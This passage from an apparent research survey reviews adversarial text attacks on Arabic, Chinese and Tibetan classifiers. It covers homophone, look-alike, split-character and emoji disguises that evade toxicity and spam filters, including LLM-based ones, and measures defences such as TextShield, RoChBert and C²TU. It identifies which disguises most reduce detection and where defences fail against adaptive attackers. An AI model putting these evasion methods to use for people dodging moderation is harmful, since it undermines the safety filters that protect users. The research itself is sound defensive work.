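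| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 57.6% |
| Altered reviews only | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| Altered reviews, shifted weights | 73.2% | 88.6% |
| Altered and unaltered reviews, shifted weights | 81.6% | 84.7% |

Training only on altered reviews lowered the LSTM's score on ordinary ones by almost 12 points. Training on both kinds nearly eliminated this drop, and most of the other networks followed a similar pattern. Radman and Duwairi did not test the mixed training without also shifting the weights, so it isn't clear how much the shift contributes to the best result.

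Oddly, after adversarial training, the LSTM did better on attacked reviews than on ordinary ones. Radman and Duwairi suggest that the network may have overfitted to the kind of altered text it saw in training. Another possible explanation is label leaking, which researchers have seen in image classifiers. The attack uses the correct label to calculate its changes, so it may push positive reviews towards one set of replacement words and negative reviews towards another. A network trained on such reviews could learn to identify the label from the replacements.

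The 84.7% therefore shows resistance only to this attack, which draws on the same ten neighbours in training and testing. Attacking the network with AraBERT's synonyms would show whether it had learned anything more general. The comparison still suggests that the quantity of altered training text matters. Radman and Duwairi generated an altered version of every training review and renewed it as the network changed, whereas Alshahrani and colleagues seem to have added only a few hundred altered texts, once.

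### Matching the defence to the change

Cleaning works best when the attacker's change carries no information the classifier needs. Adversarial training works better against changes of wording, which no simple rule can reverse.

| Change | Defence to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Added diacritics or stretched words | Remove the marks and strokes | Merges words that only the marks distinguish |
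| Variants of alif and hamza | Merge the variants | Merges some real words |
| Look-alike or sound-alike letters | Correct spelling from context, and use a model trained on noisy text | May alter dialect words |
| Broken agreement | Ignore gender and number endings on adjectives | Needs an analyser that can handle dialects |
| Synonyms and conjunctions | Train on altered and unaltered texts together | May not cover replacements from another source |
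| Paraphrases | Train on paraphrases whose labels people have checked | Checking is slow and expensive |

The evidence for these choices varies. The case for stripping diacritics rests on how the attack works, while adversarial training has measured results. Spelling correction and ignoring adjective endings are untested in Arabic. The best evidence for training on dialect text is MARBERT's strong performance, but MARBERT also differs from the other models in other ways. AraBERT's documentation lists versions trained further on about 60 million tweets in several dialects. Attacking both these and the original versions would test more cleanly whether dialect text helps.

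The order of the steps also matters. Removing marks and merging variants should come first, because a stray mark could cause a spelling corrector to make mistakes. Correction should come before splitting, so that a wrong letter doesn't cause a split in the wrong place. Adversarial training should use texts that have been through all these steps. Otherwise, part of the training will cover changes that the steps remove before classification.

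Alajmi and colleagues tested each kind of change separately, but a real attacker could combine them or pick whichever one the system handles worst. Stripping diacritics from the text would bring AraBERT back to 94% against added diacritics, but an attacker who found this out could switch to look-alike letters. AraBERT scored 0% against those, and only 21% after adversarial training.

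## How do the sounds and shapes of Chinese characters change the problem?

A word-substitution attack on Chinese has to find the words before it can replace any. The string 研究生命起源, "to study the origin of life", consists of 研究 ("study"), 生命 ("life") and 起源 ("origin"). But its first three characters, 研究生, also form the word for "graduate student". A segmenter, the program that divides text into words, might pick that word and leave 命 ("fate") on its own. If the attack then replaced 研究生 with 博士生 ("doctoral student"), the result would no longer mean "to study the origin of life".

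Liu and colleagues added a segmentation step to keep their attack from replacing half a word, but it works only when the segmenter divides the text correctly. In *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) instead replace "pieces", the strings of characters that a language model treats as units. They report that the altered texts stay fluent and still mislead strong classifiers.

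An altered character can also move the boundaries of words that the attacker didn't touch. If someone writes 明 (*míng*) for 命 (*mìng*) in the example, the segmenter won't find 生明 in any dictionary, so it may attach 生 to 研究 instead, which gives "graduate student" again. A single altered character can therefore pass several wrong words to a synonym list or keyword filter that works on whole words.

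Many large language models store common Chinese words as single tokens, so changing one character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects a model, found that tokenisers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise for this reason. Models that read one character at a time avoid this problem.

### Why can people read the altered text?

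Mandarin has about 400 syllables if we ignore tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes *míng* from *mìng*. With some 7,000 common characters, each character shares its syllable with more than a dozen others on average. *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021) gives 异 typed for 意 and 议 typed for 义 as examples of pinyin typing mistakes. Together these turn 意义 (*yìyì*, "meaning") into 异议 (also *yìyì*, "objection"). A reader who sees "the objection of life" in Chinese can recover "the meaning of life" by saying it aloud.

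A language model normally has no direct information about how a character sounds or looks. It receives each character as a number and learns a vector for it from the contexts where the character appears. 意 and 异 are both pronounced yì, but they appear in different contexts, so the model has no basis for giving them similar vectors. The same is true of look-alikes such as 比 ("compare") and 此 ("this").

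Large language models learn how characters sound but don't always use this knowledge. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) replaced the characters in common four-character idioms with homophones and asked models to recover the originals. For example, 仁截帝聆 stands for 人杰地灵 (*rén jié dì líng*), which praises a place for its outstanding people. Native speakers were right almost every time, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 62% of the time.

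Tested on each step separately, GPT-4o gave the correct pinyin for 99.6% of the altered idioms and the correct idiom for 94.6% of the pinyin spellings. Doing the two steps in turn should succeed about $0.996 \times 0.946 \approx 94\%$ of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 98%, and its reasoning often spelled out the pinyin. A BERT classifier answers in a single pass, so it can't work through the pinyin first.

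Detecting a replacement is also easier than recovering the intended word. When Yue and colleagues gave GPT-4o sentences containing homophone puns, it found the odd word 98% of the time but recovered the intended word only 71%.

### Why doesn't a spelling checker help?

A simple English spelling checker looks for strings that are not in its dictionary, such as "perfcet". A Chinese homophone swap replaces characters with other valid characters, so checking each character finds no error. Checking whole words catches some swaps but misses 异议 ("objection"), because it is an ordinary word used in the wrong place.

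Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected Chinese restaurant and business reviews that hide part of their meaning. In 333 reviews, writers replaced a word with a homophone that is itself an existing expression, such as 炒鸡 ("fried chicken") for 超级 ("super"). In 292, the homophone was meaningless, such as 灰常 ("grey often") for 非常 ("very"). A dictionary of valid words could flag only the second kind.

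A Chinese corrector therefore has to judge each character by its context. *READIN* (2023), which tests Chinese models on realistic typing and speech-input mistakes, tried a commercial corrector. On one task, a model scored 78.9 on clean text but averaged only 40.0 on the noisy versions, even after correction. Deliberate disguises may be even harder to correct. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking the Cloak!* that developers train correctors on accidental mistakes in fairly standard text, which differs a lot from abusive posts online.

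### Characters with more than one reading

A polyphonic character has more than one pronunciation, often with a different meaning for each. *ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a dictionary that lists about 700 of them among 7,000 common characters. For example, 乐 means "happy" when pronounced *lè* and "music" when pronounced *yuè*. An ordinary model uses the same number for 乐 in both cases and has to infer the meaning from context.

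When a character has more than one reading, the right homophone to replace it with depends on context. In 银行 (*yínháng*, "bank"), 行 is read *háng*, so 航 (*háng*, "navigate") can replace it. A reader can sound out 银航 and recover "bank". In 行走 (*xíngzǒu*, "to walk"), 行 is read *xíng*, so 形 (*xíng*, "shape") would work. 航 would not, because 航走 sounds like *hángzǒu*, which doesn't suggest walking.

Let $r(c, x)$ be the reading of character $c$ in text $x$, and let $R(c')$ be the set of all readings of a possible replacement $c'$. The replacement can sound right only if

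$$r(c, x) \in R(c').$$

A fixed table of homophones can't apply this rule because it doesn't know the text $x$. It either links characters that share any reading or stores one reading for each character, and both shortcuts go wrong with 行:

| Method | Replacements for 行 in "bank" | Replacements for 行 in "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Link characters that share any reading | 航, and wrongly 形 | 形, and wrongly 航 |
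| Store one reading, here *xíng* | Only 形, which is wrong | 形 |
| Choose the reading from context | 航 | 形 |

An attack that swaps characters sharing any reading will try replacing 银行 ("bank") with 银形, which no reader would take for that word. This wastes a query to the classifier or, if the classifier changes its answer, counts nonsense as a successful attack. An attack that stores only the reading *xíng* for 行 never tries 银航, which sounds the same as 银行, so it can make a classifier look safer than it is.

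A defence that gives all homophones one code, as synonym encoding does for synonyms, has the same two problems. If it links characters that share any reading, 行 joins the *háng* group to the *xíng* group, and the classifier can no longer tell "navigate" from "shape", although the two words never sound alike. Other polyphonic characters would join these groups to still more. If the defence stores only one reading per character, 银航 and 银行 may get different codes, which would let the attack succeed.

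Ma and colleagues avoid merging the groups by linking characters in pairs, so 行 can be linked to both 航 and 形 without linking those two to each other. They ignore tone and link characters that share any reading, or whose readings differ only in sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such as *n* and *l*. This misses few replacements but produces many false matches, such as matching 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") to a slang word for an internet troll. A later step has to use the context to reject these matches.

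Programs can use context quite well to choose the right pronunciation of a character that has several. In *A Polyphone BERT for Polyphone Disambiguation in Mandarin Chinese*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) split 354 such characters into 741 artificial ones with a single pronunciation each, and trained BERT on 1.4 million sentences from web novels to predict which one belonged in each position. The model was right 99.9% of the time on new sentences from the same novels, 93.0% on a set with many proper names, and 87.2% on 100 difficult sentences where one character appeared several times with different pronunciations.

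An attacker could make the right pronunciation harder to identify by removing the context. If someone replaces 银 in 银行 (*yínháng*, "bank") with 吟 (*yín*, "chant"), the program can't infer from 吟行 that 行 should be read *háng*. It might choose *xíng* instead, and the defence would then look for the wrong homophones.

Even with the correct reading, the rule above would miss the most common replacement that Wan, Li and Huang found. Reviewers wrote 滴 (*dī*, "drip") for the grammatical particle 的 102 times, usually to sound cute. The particle is normally pronounced *de*, but 的 is read *dì* in words such as 目的 ("goal"). A table that links characters by any shared reading and ignores tone would include this pair, but one that stores only *de* for 的 would not. An attack should probably choose readings from context to avoid nonsense, but a defence may need to keep the other readings.

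### How much do disguises reduce detection?

Most datasets of disguised Chinese concern offensive language, because people who post it have a reason to get past filters. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) built an early one, *ToxiCloakCN*, from 4,582 social media posts, about half of them offensive. They replaced about 30% of the characters in each post, using homophones in one version and emoji in another.

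GPT-4o, with instructions in Chinese, had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless posts) of 0.796 on the original posts, 0.727 with homophones and 0.754 with emoji. Homophones made a filter that only looked for offensive words useless, lowering its score from 0.300 to 0.003. The 0.003 is probably the F1 score for offensive posts alone, because a filter that flagged nothing would have a macro F1 of about 0.33 on these posts.

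GPT-4o's performance fell only modestly, perhaps because the homophone replacements came from a general dictionary and didn't always affect the offensive word. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, targeted the offensive wording directly. They had GPT-4o-mini find it in 2,533 toxic sentences, then disguised it in eight ways. The resulting dataset, CNTP, has 20,087 altered texts. Four native speakers helped check them and rated their readability from 1 to 5.

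Yang and colleagues then tested nine language models. The table's last column shows the average share of toxic texts that the models detected when the instructions were in Chinese.

| Disguise | Harmless example | Readability | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86% |
| Traditional characters | 樂 for 乐 ("happy") | 4.5 | 90% |
| Full pinyin | *shui* for 水 ("water") | 4.4 | 79% |
| Homophones | 异议 for 意义 ("meaning") | 4.2 | 51% |
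| Emoji | A sun symbol for 太阳 ("sun") | 3.9 | 74% |
| Changed order | 上海 ("Shanghai") for 海上 ("at sea") | 3.8 | 77% |
| Similar shapes | 此 for 比 ("compare") | 3.7 | 69% |
| Split characters | 木又寸 for 树 ("tree") | 3.5 | 69% |
| First letters of the pinyin | *sr* for 生日 ("birthday") | 3.5 | 57% |

Homophones reduced detection the most, yet people found them easier to read than most of the other disguises. The result for first letters is less clear, since people also had trouble reading them. Traditional characters didn't hide anything, because the models were probably trained on plenty of text in both scripts. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests shape-based disguises in more detail.

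GPT-4o also did worse with English instructions, detecting 21% of the texts with homophones, compared with 49% when the instructions were in Chinese.

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on only ten altered examples, which raised its detection of texts with split characters from 59% to 98%. But it also flagged 31% of harmless sentences as toxic, up from 3%. Native speakers who read its explanations found that it often misinterpreted the disguised word. It had apparently learned to flag text more readily in general. CNTP can encourage this because all its altered texts are toxic, so a model can do well on them by treating every disguised word as toxic.

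### How do real replacements differ from generated ones?

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network, in which someone had replaced a word with something that sounds similar. Only half of the comments in this dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, are offensive, so a model can't score well by flagging every replacement. The other half are jokes or typing mistakes, such as 李姐 (*Lǐ jiě*, "Miss Li") for 理解 (*lǐjiě*, "understand") and 88 (*bābā*) for 拜拜 ("bye-bye").

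The best of the seven models, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.672. It missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 of the harmless ones. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only six but missed 141. Replacing characters with other characters was harder to detect than replacing them with letters. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, scored 0.574 on character replacements and 0.891 on letter replacements.

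Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score from 0.597 to 0.533. In one case, it read a comment as an ordinary statement about a building sheltered from the wind and missed the insult that the comment was meant to sound like. Written reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 with the idioms, but in that task the model was already looking for a homophone. When a disguised sentence also makes sense literally, a model may not check what it sounds like.

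PCR-ToxiCN has no undisguised versions of the comments, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the disguise. Some of the comments might be hard to classify even in plain Chinese. Generated datasets such as CNTP allow this comparison, but Guo and colleagues argue that the rules used to generate them produce simple and predictable replacements. Real users more often choose words that sound only roughly similar, by changing the tone or swapping close consonants such as *z* and *zh*.

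In the reviews that Wan, Li and Huang collected, substitutes can sound only loosely like the words they replace. For example, people write 阔以 (*kuòyǐ*) for 可以 (*kěyǐ*, "can"), which changes both the vowel and the tone. A rule that requires identical pinyin would not generate this substitution, even if it ignored tone.

Real replacements also vary widely in frequency. Wan and colleagues found 184 different disguised expressions in 900 reviews, and 111 of them appeared only once. A list of known replacements would catch 滴 every time but miss most new ones. The true share of one-off expressions is probably higher, because the researchers found many of the reviews by searching for expressions they already knew.

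Disguised text is rare in ordinary reviews. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews and found disguised expressions in only 19, or 0.35%. In their dataset, where 12% of the reviews were disguised, the best detector they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, found 79% of the disguised reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were disguised. At the same error rates, in 10,000 ordinary reviews it would find about 28 of the 35 disguised ones and wrongly flag about 300 others. A flag from such a detector would therefore be a poor reason to remove a post automatically, especially since many disguises are harmless.

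### Tibetan and the choice of unit

Tibetan has an alphabet rather than thousands of characters, but like Chinese, it doesn't put spaces between words. A small dot, the *tsheg*, separates syllables, and a word can have one syllable or several. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced an attack that replaces syllables, a unit between the letter and the word.

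For each syllable, the attack considers all those whose vectors lie within 45 degrees of its own, and picks the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then decides which syllables to replace first using the score

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the loss of confidence when an "unknown" token hides syllable $i$, and $\Delta P_i$ is the loss when the best replacement takes its place. The attack makes these replacements in order until the label changes.

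Cao and colleagues tested the attack on two sizes of CINO, a language model that covers Tibetan and several other languages of China, using three classification tasks for each. Accuracy fell by 22 to 39 percentage points, and the reported success rates ranged from 64% to 76%. On news titles, which averaged 16 syllables, changing fewer than two syllables per title reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 67% to 31%.

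Cao and colleagues judged the altered texts by how few syllables had changed, and did not have Tibetan readers rate them. The attack can reliably split text into syllables at each *tsheg*, but this mark doesn't show where a word begins or ends. Replacing one syllable of a longer word can produce nonsense, just as replacing one character of 东西 ("thing") does in Chinese. Some of the attack's successes may therefore be on titles that no longer mean anything.

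## Which defences use the sound and shape of Chinese characters, and how well do they work?

A Chinese reader can tell that 堵搏 in a post stands for 赌博 ("gambling"), because 堵 ("block") and 搏 ("fight") sound the same as the original characters and look much like them. A classifier that represents characters only by their contexts can't use either similarity. Several Chinese defences use sound and shape, either by correcting the text first or by changing the vectors that the classifier works with.

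### Translating altered text back

*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) combines both approaches. It first runs the text through a translation network that turns altered Chinese into ordinary Chinese. For example, the network changes 远离堵搏 to 远离赌博 ("keep away from gambling").

The researchers trained the translator on 2 million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. They altered the originals in six ways: inserting a stray character, writing a word in pinyin, splitting a character into its parts, switching to traditional characters, replacing a character with one that looks similar, and replacing a character with one that sounds similar.

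The classifier then receives three vectors for each character, derived from the contexts where it appears, a small picture of it, and its pinyin. Since 赌 and 堵 are both *du*, their pinyin vectors are identical, which helps when the translator misses the swap.

Li and colleagues tested TextShield on 2,000 abusive posts they had collected in which users had altered words. On posts with a single altered word, a convolutional network detected 48.8% without a defence, 49.1% with an ordinary spelling corrector and 92.2% with TextShield. The network's accuracy on unaltered posts stayed at 88%.

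They also attacked the whole system with a Chinese version of TextBugger, which finds the most important words and alters them. It could change up to four words in posts of about 40 characters. The attack success rate was 86.0% without a defence, 62.2% with the sound and shape vectors, 37.5% with the translator and 21.9% with both. The same attack defeated the abuse filters of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and NetEase 87% to 94% of the time.

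The translator was trained on the same six kinds of change that the attack used, so the 21.9% may be optimistic. In the real abusive posts, the translator corrected more than 60% of the inserted characters but fewer than 20% of the sound-alike replacements. Pinyin with a stray dot, such as *zha.ng*, was particularly hard for the system.

### Linking similar characters in a graph

A translator learns similarities from millions of examples. AdvGraph, a later system from an overlapping team, writes them down in advance. Li, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation*, built it as follows:

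1. Each of about 3,000 common characters becomes a point in a graph.
2. A link joins two characters if their pinyin is identical or becomes identical when one letter is removed, as with *yin* and *ying*.
3. Further links join each character to the ten that look most like it. An image network finds these after training on 10,000 hand-labelled examples.
4. A program called node2vec takes random walks along the links. It gives two characters similar vectors if walks from them tend to pass through the same neighbours.
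5. The classifier processes the ordinary vectors and the graph vectors separately, then combines the results to choose a label.

In a graph of the five characters 行, 航, 杭, 形 and 刑 that links those sharing a reading, 行 has four neighbours and each of the others has two. 行 is *háng* in 银行 ("bank") and *xíng* in 行走 ("walk"). 航 ("navigate") and 杭 (the first character of "Hangzhou") are both *háng*, while 形 ("shape") and 刑 ("punishment") are both *xíng*.

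Suppose that the five vectors start with equal length and nothing in common, so the cosine similarity between any two is 0. A simple way to use the links is to replace each vector $v_i$ with half of itself plus half the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$v_i' = \frac{1}{2}\,v_i + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} v_j.$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of character $i$. The new vector for 航 is one half 航, one quarter 行 and one quarter 杭. The new vector for 行 is one half 行 and one eighth each of its four neighbours. This raises the similarity between 行 and 航 from 0 to 0.64. If someone writes 银航 for "bank", the classifier now receives input that partly resembles the word it learned.

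However, 行 becomes just as similar to 形, and even 航 and 形 become slightly similar. Giving each reading of 行 its own point in the graph solves both problems:

| Pair of characters | No graph | One point for 行 | One point per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 行 in "bank" and 航 (*háng*) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 行 in "bank" and 形 (*xíng*) | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 航 (*háng*) and 形 (*xíng*) | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

AdvGraph learns its vectors from random walks instead of this average, so its figures would differ. But it has only one vector per character, so it can't distinguish the readings of 行.

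Spammers often write 崴 for 微, the first character of WeChat's Chinese name, to hide an invitation to contact them. AdvGraph doesn't link the two characters directly, but its random walks can still give them similar vectors through indirect connections.

Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on spam advertisements and film reviews. On 1,000 advertisements that spammers had disguised, AdvGraph raised an LSTM's accuracy from 61.8% to 89.8%, while a spelling corrector raised it to 74.3%. When TextBugger attacked the LSTM and its defence together, the attack's success rate was 39.2% with AdvGraph and 73.8% with the spelling corrector.

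### Adding the graph to BERT

AdvGraph's experiments used small networks trained from scratch. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to BERT and expanded the graph to 7,707 characters and about 110,000 links.

AdvGraph's image network depends heavily on layout, so it misses the similarity between 微 and 薇. The second character contains the whole of the first, but the extra strokes on top push it down. RoChBert changes the graph by also comparing the sequence of strokes used to write each character, which reveals shared parts wherever they appear.

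RoChBert adds the graph during fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns a particular task. BERT produces a vector for each character as usual. A separate layer condenses the graph vectors for the whole text into one summary, and RoChBert attaches a copy to each of BERT's vectors. Another layer combines each pair before the model assigns a label. The original graph vectors stay fixed, so fine-tuning can't erase the similarities they contain.

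The method also makes adversarial training more efficient. An attack often needs several swaps to change a label, and RoChBert trains on the partly altered texts as well as the final one. On hotel and product reviews, it generated enough altered texts from only 17% to 25% of the training set.

On film reviews, RoChBert reduced TextBugger's success rate against BERT from 60.2% to 29.2% when the attack could change at most 20% of the characters. Zhang and colleagues then tested the parts separately:

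| Version | Success rate, at most 20% changed | Success rate, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 60.2% | 78.8% |
| With the graph | 50.3% | 71.5% |
| With the extra training texts | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| With both, simply joined | 19.4% | 73.2% |
| Full RoChBert | 29.2% | 36.4% |

The graph alone helped only modestly. Simply joining it to BERT and adding the training texts gave the best protection against small changes, but an attacker who kept changing characters usually succeeded. The full system's mixing layers seem to help mainly against these heavier attacks, which also make the text harder to read.

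### Showing the model what a character might stand for

*Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024) presents CHANGE, a method that uses a graph to add possible originals of altered characters to the text. CHANGE labels each link in the graph as a similar sound, a similar shape or a replacement by pinyin.

CHANGE first uses a language model to find the characters that fit their context worst. In 薇信, a disguised spelling of 微信 ("WeChat"), the model might pick 薇. CHANGE then looks up what 薇 could stand for and adds 微 to the end of the text, with a marker for the kind of change. Each added character can interact only with the suspicious one, so wrong suggestions do not affect the rest of the sentence.

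The model then has to be trained to use the suggestions. Xiong and colleagues pretrain it further on altered text, where it has to find the altered characters, identify the kind of change and predict hidden characters. About ten hours of this training was enough for a BERT-sized model.

On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, CHANGE raised a Chinese BERT's F1 score from 64.4 to 68.0 on text altered with its own graph. It also raised F1 from 59.4 to 62.7 on text altered by Argot, an attack that other researchers designed. The second gain is better evidence, because the first test used only replacements from CHANGE's own graph.

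CHANGE also raised the F1 score on real scam messages from 82.8 to 85.9. The test set had only about 400 messages, half of them scams, so the higher recall means the model caught about seven more scams. Precision also rose, from 75.7% to 78.7%, so the model wasn't simply flagging more messages.

### Learning sound and shape during pretraining

ChineseBERT, by Sun and colleagues, includes sound and shape from the beginning of pretraining. For each character, it combines an ordinary vector $c$, a shape vector $g$ and a sound vector $p$:

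$$e = W\,[c;\, g;\, p].$$

The brackets mean that the three vectors are joined end to end, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The shape vector comes from pictures of the character in three fonts. For the sound vector, the program pypinyin uses dictionary rules and machine learning to choose the character's reading, such as *yuè* or *lè* for 乐, from its context. A small network then turns the letters and tone of this reading into a vector.

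This approach should help with homophones. The second characters of 银行 and the disguised 银航 have the same sound vector if pypinyin outputs *háng* for 行, but their other two vectors still differ.

Sun and colleagues designed ChineseBERT to understand ordinary text and didn't test it against attacks. On a task that involves finding names, its F1 score was 81.7, compared with 80.1 without the shape vectors and 80.5 without the sound vectors.

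In their RoChBert experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested ChineseBERT against the TextBugger attack. On hotel and product reviews, the attack succeeded 42.7% of the time when it could change at most 20% of the characters, compared with 69.3% against BERT. On film reviews, the rates were almost the same, at 59.4% and 60.2%. The benefit was probably uneven because ChineseBERT was trained on ordinary text, so it had the sound of each character but little training in using it to recognise a wrong one.

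ChineseBERT also depends on pypinyin to choose the right reading of a character. Polyphone BERT, Zhang and colleagues' model with a separate token for each reading, makes this choice itself. Given 泊, for example, it compares the probabilities of the tokens for *pō* ("lake") and *bó* ("moor") in context and chooses the more likely one.

The extra tokens make the model 0.55% larger. On the hardest test sentences, it was about four points more accurate than the best standard BERT classifier.

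Polyphone BERT is a speech synthesis tool, not a defence. But a defence could use its output to choose which point in a similarity graph to use for 行, as in the last column of the five-character example. None of these studies tried this combination.

### Restoring the disguised word

Ma and colleagues take a narrower approach. Their method, C²TU, looks for disguised versions of words on a list of known toxic terms.

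Suppose that the list contains 赌博 ("gambling") and a post contains 堵搏. C²TU compares them character by character using the homophone graph. 堵 has a link to 赌, and 搏 has a link to 博, so 堵搏 is a possible disguise. A language model then calculates the probability of the original sentence $X$ and of the sentence $X'$ with 赌博 restored. C²TU makes the replacement only if

$$\log P(X') > \log P(X).$$

If a sentence has several words that may be disguised, C²TU first restores the one whose replacement raises the probability most. It then recalculates the probabilities for the others, since each restored word makes the context clearer. The method needs no training. One version uses BERT to calculate the probabilities, and another uses Baichuan2-7B, a larger Chinese model.

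The language model is needed to reject the graph's many false matches. Without it, only 9.7% of the character corrections were right on ToxiCloakCN, Xiao and colleagues' collection of disguised posts. With Baichuan2 as the language model, 90.4% were right, but the share of disguised characters restored fell from 77.8% to 64.1%.

The table gives F1 scores for restoring individual characters in ToxiCloakCN and COLD, another collection of Chinese posts. Simple-CSC is a spelling corrector that also uses a language model.

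| Method | ToxiCloakCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|
| Matching without a language model | 17.3 | 87.4 |
| Simple-CSC | 43.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked to correct the text | 8.6 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o, asked to correct the text | 9.7 | 29.9 |
| C²TU with BERT | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| C²TU with Baichuan2 | 75.0 | 93.3 |

The researchers generated the disguises from the same word lists that C²TU uses, which gave it a large advantage. On COLD, matching words against the list was enough to score 87.4. The prompt for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 didn't include the list, and both models date from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the list.

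The gap between C²TU and spelling correction was also smaller when people judged the results. Three evaluators read 200 restored posts and found no remaining disguise in 89% of those restored by C²TU with Baichuan2 and 77% of those restored by the spelling corrector Simple-CSC.

Characters with more than one pronunciation still caused errors for C²TU. In one post, 女省 stood for 女生 (*nǚshēng*, "girl"). 省 is usually pronounced *shěng* but can also be *xǐng*, so C²TU linked it to 性 (*xìng*) and restored 女性 ("woman") instead. Using context to choose the pronunciation might not have helped, because 女省 isn't a normal word.

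C²TU can also restore look-alike characters if a graph of shapes replaces the graph of sounds. With that change, it scored 94.9 for restoring whole sentences, compared with 67.9 for Simple-CSC. Ma and colleagues measured only how well the methods restored text, so it isn't clear how much restoring the text would improve a classifier's decisions.

### How demanding were the attacks?

The best evidence comes from the three systems whose designers attacked the classifier and its defence together:

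| System | Classifier and task | Attack success rate | Accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextShield | Convolutional network, abusive posts | 86.0% → 21.9% | 88% → 88% |
| AdvGraph | LSTM, spam | 75.7% → 39.2% | 89.3% → 91.4% |
| RoChBert | BERT, film reviews, at most 20% of characters changed | 60.2% → 29.2% | 93.0% → 92.8% |

The tasks and limits differ between systems, so the table can't be used to rank them. Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can query the whole system. Of the altered texts that had fooled an undefended classifier, 8.8% also fooled TextShield. When the attack targeted TextShield itself, its success rate was 21.9%.

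These attacks were only partly adaptive. The attacker could see which changes worked but had to choose from a fixed set, and the defences were designed for most of the changes in it. An attacker who knew how AdvGraph works would look for replacements that it doesn't link to the original characters. Its rule would not link *n* with *l*, or *kuo* with *ke*, although reviewers already write 阔以 for 可以 ("can").

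RoChBert was tested against attacks that it hadn't seen in training. After training with TextBugger, it reduced the success rate of PWWS on film reviews from 61.1% to 27.3%. But both attacks replaced characters with others that looked or sounded similar, and they differ mainly in how they choose which words to change, so this didn't test RoChBert against a new kind of change.

Disguises written by real users are a better test, because users aren't restricted to a researcher's list. But the disguised posts used to test TextShield were all abusive or pornographic, and those used to test AdvGraph were all spam or negative reviews. As with CNTP, a classifier could therefore score well by flagging any text with odd characters. The same could be true of CHANGE's test set, because 90% of the scams were disguised, while the researchers chose the harmless messages at random. All three systems need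 testing on harmless disguised text like the examples Guo and colleagues collected.

Most of the defences changed accuracy on unaltered text by only a point or two. The main exception was RoChBert, which lowered BERT's accuracy from 71.6% to 67.3% on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell only to 70.3% when the extra training texts were made with random changes instead of TextBugger's, so the choice of training texts seems to explain much of the loss.

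### Does a fixed graph go out of date?

Ma and colleagues argue that the word list will go out of date faster than the graph, because characters and their pronunciations change slowly. Their results support this, since expanding the graph from 3,613 characters to 20,992 lowered the F1 score for restoring whole sentences only from 70.0 to 68.4. A graph can also be used to recognise a new disguise, as long as it links the right characters. But C²TU can't restore a new slang term until someone adds it to the list.

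A graph of single characters fails when writers replace one character with several. For example, they can split 加 ("add") into 力口, or imitate it with the Japanese katakana カロ. C²TU compares only strings of equal length, so it would miss both.

*SinoGlyphBench* tested 12 large language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on these two kinds of disguise. Splitting characters made the models get 23% of their correct decisions on the original posts wrong, and replacing parts of characters with foreign look-alikes made them get 25% wrong. But two annotators who saw 572 altered forms without context identified the original characters more than 99% of the time.

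The models lost 18% of their correct decisions even when only the text around the key words was altered. A defence that restores only words on a list of toxic terms would not prevent this loss.

A larger graph could include sequences such as 力口, but the defence would need to check the context before joining the two characters, since 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth") are also ordinary characters. TextShield's translator is more flexible because its output can be longer or shorter than its input, and its training already includes split characters. It would need new examples and more training to handle katakana look-alikes.

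### What could be rebuilt for Japanese, Korean and Arabic?

Li and colleagues tested TextShield, without its sound vectors, on English film reviews, and it reduced the attack success rate from 88.0% to 26.5%. The translator and the shape vectors can therefore work outside Chinese, at least where researchers can generate enough altered sentences. None of these studies tested Japanese, Korean or Arabic, but their writing systems suggest which parts would transfer.

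A **Japanese** defence could reuse many of the shape links, because Japanese uses many of the same characters. The sound links would need rebuilding, and choosing the right reading would matter even more than in Chinese. For example, 生 is read *sei* in the word for "student", *nama* in "draught beer" and *i* in "to live". A graph with one point for 生 would connect many characters that have little in common. The defence also couldn't convert every カ to 力, since ordinary Japanese uses both.

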